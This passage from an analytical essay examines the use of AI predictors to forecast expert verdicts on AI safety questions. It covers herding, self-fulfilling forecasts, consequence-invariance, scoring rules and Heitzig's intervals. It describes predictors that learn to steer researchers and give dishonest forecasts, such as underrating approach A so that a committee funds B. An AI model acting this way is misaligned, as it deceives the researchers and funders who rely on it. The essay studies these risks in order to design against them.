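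The contest improved Shah's thinking in at least one respect. An entrant questioned the 0.1%, and Shah agreed that it was far too confident. But he read the entries before he settled on his answer, so we can't tell from the result whether they predicted his answer or influenced it. The result also covers only one person's judgment on one question. Under Ought's plan for real use, he would work through the arguments in depth one time in ten, and otherwise skim them and adopt the predicted view, which would save him many hours. If everyone in a field did the same, nine out of ten of their judgments would be copied from a forecast.

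In a more recent study with many more experts, Bao and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the ratings that surveyed scientists had given AI-generated hypotheses. General-purpose models given the same instructions as the scientists did poorly, with correlations of at most 0.35. The team then trained a model on the scientists' ratings and tested how often it could pick which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher, where chance is 50%.

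| Predictor | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best existing model of human preferences | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |

For comparison, two reviewers at the same conference who judged the same pair of papers preferred the same one 61% of the time. The trained models scored higher than that, though they were rating hypotheses rather than finished papers. Better general-purpose models have been released since this study, and they may score higher than the ones it tested.

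Human disagreement limits how accurate any such predictor can be. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) had three graduate students compare 60 pairs of proposals, each pair containing one written by a model and one derived from a published paper. All three agreed on only 5 to 12% of pairs, depending on the quality being judged. Three people choosing at random between "first", "second" and "tie" would agree about 11% of the time. When experts are this divided, a predictor may be able to forecast a panel's overall split but not any one member's choice.

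An accurate forecast of experts' judgments also reproduces their biases. The scientists in Bao's study were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, and considered them more likely to be true. A predictor that learned this would correctly forecast that experts will favour familiar ideas, and a field that followed its forecasts would drift further towards what it already believed.

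Predicting what a community will work on raises a different problem, because vague forecasts are easier to fulfil. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models propose up to five ideas based on a field's past papers, then checked the ideas against later papers, in 624 tests across 52 topics. One older, smaller family of models scored above GPT-4.1, but its forecasts were also broader, and Li and colleagues couldn't say how much of its advantage came from that. A vague claim about corrigibility would likewise be easier to get experts to accept.

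Users may not learn a model's judgment even when it is accurate. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on 40 research questions drawn from newly accepted papers. When asked for a judgment, the model correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. Researchers who relied on those answers might abandon open questions, thinking someone had already studied them.

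None of these studies measures how well a model predicts a whole field's verdict on a conceptual question. The closest figures are accuracies of around two-thirds for choices between two hypotheses. Suppose a predictor correctly names, 67% of the time, which side a panel of 11 independent experts will take, and is equally likely to miss whether the panel is right or wrong. The panel would be right 92% of the time, but someone who followed the predictor would be right only 64% of the time, worse than our researcher does alone. She gains from deferring to the predictor only if it names the panel's side at least 74% of the time.

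## How to ask for and release such forecasts

A more accurate predictor would be safer to follow, but it could still distort a field's judgment. It might produce forecasts that steer researchers, for instance toward agreement, because a more united field is easier to predict. Researchers might also herd, following even honest forecasts instead of thinking for themselves. Developers can reduce steering through how they train and score the predictor, but herding depends more on what people ask it and how its operators release the answers.

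### Training a predictor not to steer

LawZero illustrates steering with a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and also predicts the team's results. He can be sure of an accurate prediction if he forecasts a loss and then throws the game. A predictor that influences researchers could also make its own forecasts come true, and it may learn to do so if training rewards it for being right.

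Under consequence-invariance, Bengio and colleagues require that nothing in training reward, penalize, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers. This covers the training objective, the rule for updating the model, and the choice of which saved version to keep. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, and users can ask about them, but training doesn't reward it for causing one effect over another.

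The formal definition uses relabelings of future events. Let σ be a relabeling that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the probabilities that the Predictor's starting assumptions give to events. A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under every such relabeling:

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x).$$

In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves one step at a time, left or right, along a line. Any forecast that gives a step to the right a chance between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling, because the forecast chance becomes the true one. Left and right are mirror images, so if the Predictor's forecasts make a step right more likely at −3, they must make a step left more likely by the same amount at +3. The Predictor therefore can't steer the marker to +5 from every starting point, because steps to the right would have to be more likely at both positions.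 It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image.

A vote on definition D lacks this symmetry because the field already leans against D, so swapping acceptance and rejection changes the probabilities. The formal definition doesn't stop a Predictor from favouring one outcome. Protection against this has to come from the training process, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the invariance of that process is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour.

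Users could also accidentally bring back the reward for steering outcomes. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists economic competition among the ways that predictors could come to do this even if nobody trains them to. Suppose several developers offer predictors of expert verdicts and researchers keep the one with the best record. In a field that follows predicted wins but ignores predicted losses, a forecast of 61.5% scores better than a forecast of 45%, the field's real opinion. Researchers would then choose the predictor that creates a false majority.

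Consequence-invariance also doesn't prevent readers from deferring to the forecast. Premises 1 to 4 of the argument are about what researchers and funders do, so they can all be true even if the predictor is perfectly disinterested.

### What scoring rules can and cannot do

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. It is strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Squared error has this property, as long as the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasts that do influence it. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen after announcing it, so every honest forecast is a fixed point. For every strictly proper rule, they find situations where the best-scoring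 forecast isn't honest, even when only one forecast is honest and people's reactions dampen errors.

Suppose 30% of a field would accept a definition without a forecast, and 30% of researchers defer in the way Case A describes, splitting in the same proportion as the forecast. The only honest forecast is 30%. If the operators score the predictor on the verdict of one researcher picked at random, its expected squared error is

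$$L(p) = v(1-v) + (v-p)^2, \qquad v = 0.21 + 0.3p.$$

Here v(1 − v) measures how hard a single verdict is to guess, and (v − p)² is the squared gap between the forecast p and the actual share v. The expected error is smallest when the predictor announces 15%, after which 25.5% of the field accepts. That forecast is 10.5 points too low, but it makes the field more united, and the expected error falls from 0.210 to 0.201.

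The operators could avoid most of this by scoring the forecast against the whole field's share. In this example, the share is certain once the forecast is released, so the predictor can't gain by making the share more predictable, and only a forecast of 30% gets a perfect score. But in a Case B field, every self-fulfilling forecast would get a perfect score, so this method gives no reason to prefer one over another.

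For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a specially designed scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the operators want, if they know a limit on how strongly people react. The rule has to penalise some errors far more heavily than others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half. The rule also favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point. In Case B, the exponential version in their proof would favour 61.5% over 31.5%, and its mirror image would do the reverse.

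With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to honest ones. This limit would apply to a forecast of whether experts will find a definition too strict, about right or too loose. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the best-scoring forecasts under squared error were an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

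Oesterheld and colleagues get better results from training methods that treat people's latest reaction as fixed. The developers observe what happened after the last forecast, fit the next forecast to it, and repeat. Under suitable conditions, this leads to an honest forecast without rewarding the predictor for reaching a particular one. In Case B, however, the first forecast still determines which honest forecast the field ends up with.

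### Setting predictors against each other

Forecasters can also avoid influencing the outcome they predict by making a separate forecast for each possible decision, as in Boeken's remedy. But people make only one of those decisions, so nobody can check the other forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example where a scoring rule rewards a correct forecast for the decision people make, but also rewards a false one for the alternative. In another example, the best-scoring forecasts for both decisions are wrong.

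Suppose a grant committee can fund only one of two approaches to corrigibility. A has a 50% chance of success and B has a 25% chance. The committee will fund whichever looks better, and will score the predictor by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the predictor is honest, the committee funds A, and the expected score is −0.69. If the predictor gives A only a 20% chance, the committee funds B, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because B's failure is easier to predict. The committee never finds out that the forecast for A was dishonest, because nobody tries A. The numbers come from an example that Hudson takes from earlier work on decision-making.

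Hudson's solution is to ask two predictors and give each its own score minus the other's. If the committee funds a more predictable approach, both predictors score better by the same amount, so neither gains on the other. The committee judges each approach by the more favourable of its two forecasts. If one predictor now gives A a 20% chance and the other honestly gives it 50%, the committee funds A, and the dishonest predictor loses by an average of 0.22. If both are dishonest, either can win by becoming honest. Hudson proves that mutual honesty is an equilibrium and that the committee picks the best option in every equilibrium. In experiments in a simple simulation, training models this way improved both forecasts and decisions, and could remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

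The main result assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. If one knows nothing and always answers 50%, its score is −0.69 whatever happens. Subtracting that constant from the better-informed predictor's score doesn't change its incentives, so it would again gain by steering the committee towards B. The method also needs a decision-maker who can commit to a rule, which a grant committee could do but a thousand separate readers couldn't. And if both predictors honestly forecast that experts will reject D, researchers may find this more persuasive than a single forecast, even if the predictors learned from the same papers.

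### Four answers to the same question

The way people phrase a question also affects what they get from an honest predictor. Take the Case B field again, but with a steep ramp in place of the sharp cutoff, so that the deferring researchers go from all rejecting D at a forecast of 48% to all accepting it at 52%. The field's operators could publish any of these answers:

| What the operators ask for | Answer | Verdict after publication |
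|---|---|---|
| The share who would accept D if nobody read the answer | 45% | 31.5% |
| A single forecast that stays true once published | 31.5% or 61.5% | The same as the forecast |
| Heitzig's interval | 31.5% to 45% | 31.5% |
| Heitzig's even-handed interval | 31.5% to 61.5% | Somewhere in that range |

The question in the first row is a counterfactual query about what would happen if nobody read the predictor's answer. Heitzig objects that a person who has read the answer was never in that situation, because she already intended to read it when she asked. If the outcome depends on what people believe, the answer therefore describes a situation other than the real one. In this example, acceptance would be 45% if nobody read the answer, but it ends up at 31.5% once people do.

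That is a good objection if our researcher wants to predict next year's survey. If she wants evidence about D, she should ask what people would conclude if nobody read the forecast. The 45% is an estimate of what 1,000 people would conclude by judging for themselves, while the 31.5% includes 300 people who only followed the forecast. A counterfactual answer is still useful after publication if it is clearly labeled as not predicting the survey. But the label won't stop people from deferring, and 300 of them may still treat 45% as a defeat for D.

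Asking for a single forecast that stays true is a self-referential query, because the answer has to allow for its own effect. A forecast near 50.5% would also stay true, but it is unstable. In the Scientist AI design, the Scaffold has to choose between the other two forecasts that stay true, and Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit, audited criteria. Their suggested criteria include accuracy on fixed data, how closely a forecast matches its own predicted result, and a lower predicted chance of harm.

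For definition D, both stable forecasts match their results perfectly, so only something like the harm criterion could decide between them. If the designers' list of harms included creating a majority that wouldn't otherwise exist, the Scaffold would choose the 31.5% forecast, although that forecast still exaggerates the opposition to D.

The designers could also have the Scaffold withhold any forecast whose stable values fall on both sides of 50%, which would let the field reach 45% by itself. Readers would lose little, since they could learn little from such a forecast except that the question is close. They might infer that from the refusal, but they wouldn't have a predicted winner to join.

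### How Heitzig's interval works

Heitzig doesn't try to stop forecasts from influencing people. He wants to take away the predictor's choice among self-fulfilling answers, because a capable system could learn to use that choice to bring about outcomes it prefers. His method fixes a rule in advance and reports a range of values:

1. Ask what the verdict will be if the predictor gives no answer. This is 45%, so the range must include 45%.
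2. Ask what happens if the predictor announces 45%. The verdict falls to 31.5%, so the range must stretch from 31.5% to 45%.
3. Ask what happens if readers adopt any number or narrower range within it. The verdict is 31.5% every time, which the range already includes, so the procedure stops.

Step 3 is included because a reader given a range may settle on part of it and act on that, and the published answer should still hold if she does. A wider range gives readers more ways to narrow it, so widening the range never removes a possible reaction. Heitzig can therefore use the Knaster-Tarski theorem to prove that a smallest suitable answer always exists.

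For interval answers, the result has a simple formula. Let a be the no-forecast baseline, and let p* be the value that results from starting at a and repeatedly replacing the forecast with the verdict it would produce. The interval is

$$C = [\min(a,p^*),\ \max(a,p^*)].$$

The formula depends on three assumptions. The reaction must be continuous, which is why this example has a ramp instead of a sudden jump at 50%. It must be monotone, so a higher forecast never lowers the verdict. Readers must also not overshoot, so when they see a range, they never reach a verdict outside those they would reach from its individual values.

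The second assumption fails if the field is contrarian. If the 300 researchers all side with the predicted loser, the same steps take the forecast from 45% up to 61.5% and then down to 31.5%. Heitzig's method still produces a range to publish, but it is much less informative because it has to cover everything from 31.5% to 61.5%.

The interval also leaves out 61.5%, because repeatedly correcting the forecast from a start of 45% would never reach it. For operators who think this omits a real possibility, Heitzig offers an even-handed version that starts with the baseline and every self-fulfilling single forecast. For D, this gives 31.5% to 61.5%. Deferring researchers who see a range that covers both a win and a loss may find no majority to join and judge D themselves, which would return the verdict to 45%. Nobody seems to have tested whether people react this way, and some might just take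 the midpoint, 46.5%, as the forecast.

Neither version prevents herding. Researchers who read "31.5% to 45%" still end up at 31.5%, because every value in the range implies that D will lose. But the interval at least includes the 45% baseline, which shows readers that independent judges would have been more evenly divided.

The method also depends on an accurate estimate of the baseline. Suppose the predictor puts the baseline at 51% when it is actually 45%. The same steps then give an interval of 51% to 65.7%. When the field reads this, acceptance rises to between 54% and 61.5%, which is inside the published interval and seems to confirm it. Heitzig lists a related problem as an open question. The method needs estimates for every answer the operators might give, but outcomes can only be used to check the estimate for the answer they actually gave.

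### Collecting judgments before anyone sees the forecast

Operators can make premise 1 false by having people record their own verdict before they see the forecast. A researcher who has written "reject, because D permits manipulation" leaves that objection on record even if she later changes her mind, so others can still examine it. Operators should keep the first verdicts separate from the revised ones and use only the first verdicts in the next forecast. Otherwise they would count the earlier forecast's influence as evidence.

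Metaculus, an online platform that combines thousands of people's forecasts, hides its combined forecast from users for a period, which makes copying harder. Without this period, a user who always copied the combined forecast would do well on one of the platform's accuracy scores. Metaculus has also considered a leaderboard that counts only each person's last forecast before the hidden period ends, which would reward judgment over constant updating.

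The best evidence for this practice is the Estimize experiment, where hiding other users' forecasts from randomly chosen people improved the consensus. The forecasts were of company earnings, and nobody has shown the same effect for conceptual questions. Committing first also doesn't stop people from changing their judgments afterwards. The medical school reviewers who saw invented scores had already scored the proposals alone, and some still changed their scores.

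The main drawback is the time this takes. Forming a careful view of D may take a month, and a researcher in a hurry could enter a random verdict to unlock the forecast. Operators could make this harder by also asking for a short reason. They could also let newcomers and grant-makers read the forecast without first committing to a verdict, as long as nobody counts their later verdicts as independent.

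Delaying publication gives the same protection to people who haven't yet started thinking about D, and the delay can be fairly short. In the earlier example, the majority of 11 independent judges was right 92% of the time. This would rise to 97.4% with 21 judges and 99.0% with 31. If researchers' evidence is reasonably independent, the operators could publish after about 30 people have committed, instead of waiting for a set date.

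While a forecast is withheld, people with no evidence of their own go without a forecast that could help them. The delay works only if researchers can't get a similar forecast elsewhere. Any researcher can ask a general-purpose model what experts will think of D, and the answer may be worse but could still influence them. A rule that asks people to commit to a judgment before seeing the forecast has the same weakness, so both measures depend on researchers wanting to keep their judgment independent.

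### Giving readers more than one number

A forecast that 62% of experts will accept D could mean that every panel would split close to 62 to 38, or that there is a 62% chance that everyone accepts and a 38% chance that everyone rejects. An application gets the 62% by averaging probabilities from the Scientist AI, and those probabilities would distinguish these cases. The operators could publish the whole distribution, along with the number of people known to have judged D without seeing a forecast.

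Releasing the full distribution of forecast judgments mainly weakens premise 2, because a wide distribution gives readers less reason to side with a predicted winner. Stating how few people judged independently would also help with premise 3, since readers could then discount the other judgments. The added detail takes some attention to read, and many readers will probably look only at the average. The support for this approach is mostly theoretical and comes from the cascade model.

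Reasons could help readers more than a distribution, because readers can check them. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a forecasting site where people share their reasoning so that they can challenge their own assumptions. Operators of a verdict forecast could publish the strongest objections to D next to the figure, including ones that few experts hold.

But the reasons behind a verdict forecast may have little to do with whether D is any good. The forecast might be 62% because D's author is well known and most experts have read only the abstract. Disclosing this would be useful, because our researcher would then know to put little weight on the figure. Listing only the arguments for D would make the forecast more persuasive than it should be.

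### Asking about the definition itself

Our researcher could instead ask the predictor whether it is true that any agent that satisfies D would manipulate its overseers, and ask for the supporting arguments. In the Scientist AI design, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on a query, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. The system can then release these statements with its answer, as a mathematician might supply a proof sketch. If someone has claimed that D prevents manipulation, the Explainer must propose the claim itself as one of its statements, and not only explain why the person made it.

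A truth query also avoids having to choose among self-fulfilling answers. Announcing a forecast can change how many people accept D, but not whether agents that satisfy D manipulate anyone. Heitzig proves that his interval shrinks to a single number when the answer doesn't affect the outcome. For a question like this one, all four answers in the table would be the same.

The practice addresses premises 2 and 3 by replacing an appeal to the majority with claims that readers can dispute one at a time. Training is also meant to penalize a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion. But Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have fully solved the problem of eliciting all of a model's knowledge, and the Predictor's forecasts could depend on something it can't express in words.

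Researchers can herd on truth queries too. If 300 people copy the predictor's 30% probability that D is safe, their judgments add no evidence, and if the 30% is wrong, they all share the error. The answer may also be unhelpful, because with almost no direct observations about corrigibility, a cautious Predictor should often give a probability that reflects deep uncertainty, or the Scaffold should decline to answer. No experiment has compared how much researchers defer to answers to truth queries and to verdict forecasts.

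### Keeping some researchers out

Suppose the operators withhold the forecast from 100 randomly chosen members of the 1,000-person field. This blocks premise 1 for those 100 but hardly changes the overall verdict, since the deference share falls only from 30% to about 27%. It is useful because it lets the operators estimate the forecast's influence. If 45% of the excluded group and 61.5% of everyone else accept D, the estimate is the difference, 16.5 points. With a group of 100, the estimate of the baseline has a standard error of about five points, so a gap of this size would show up most of the time.

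The excluded group would also supply some of the data that Heitzig's method lacks. The operators could compare the predictor's estimate of the baseline with verdicts from people who saw no forecast, and they could score a counterfactual answer the same way. Without such a group, nobody would observe the situation that the answer describes.

These records could also weaken premise 5. In the Scientist AI design, the operators could label each recorded claim with whether its author had seen a forecast, so that the next Predictor could give less weight to papers whose authors had. This would take far less work than trying to find out years later who had seen one.

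The excluded researchers lose a forecast that might have helped them, and colleagues may tell them what it was. The practice also needs a large field. If only 40 people work on corrigibility and the operators exclude ten, the standard error is about 16 points, so the operators would learn almost nothing from a single question. They could rotate the excluded group across many questions and pool the results, much as the Estimize experiment did.

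### Reserving money for unpopular approaches

Even if people follow the forecast despite all this, funders can keep premise 4 from holding by setting money aside for approaches that the field disfavours. In the earlier example with 100 researchers and two approaches, suppose everyone would otherwise work on the more promising one. Reserving 10 places for the other would give the field about half the gain it would get from the best split, and reserving 20 would give it nearly four-fifths.

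Reserving places for the disfavoured approach in case it works also does little harm in a field of that size. If the approach turns out to be hopeless, moving ten people to it lowers the chance of success by only 0.3 percentage points, and moving 20 lowers it by 0.7, because the popular approach already had more people than it could use well.

Reserving places can hurt a small field much more than a large one. With 20 researchers, reserving four places leaves the chance of success almost unchanged at 37.9% if the second approach is as good as the example assumes, but lowers it by about five percentage points if that approach is hopeless. For a subject with a few dozen specialists, funders might do better to pay one or two people to keep working on a rival account of corrigibility and look for flaws in the favoured one.

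The evidence for reserved funding comes from models like this one and from the theoretical result that payments for going against the crowd can restore learning. A committee that used the verdict forecast to decide which unpopular approaches to fund would bring back the influence it was trying to avoid, so it should rely on judgments recorded before people saw the forecast, or draw lots among proposals that meet a basic standard. Giving each team different advice, as in the simulations by Fazelpour and colleagues, could also keep more approaches in use without a special fund, but it requires a predictor that can take each team's work into account.
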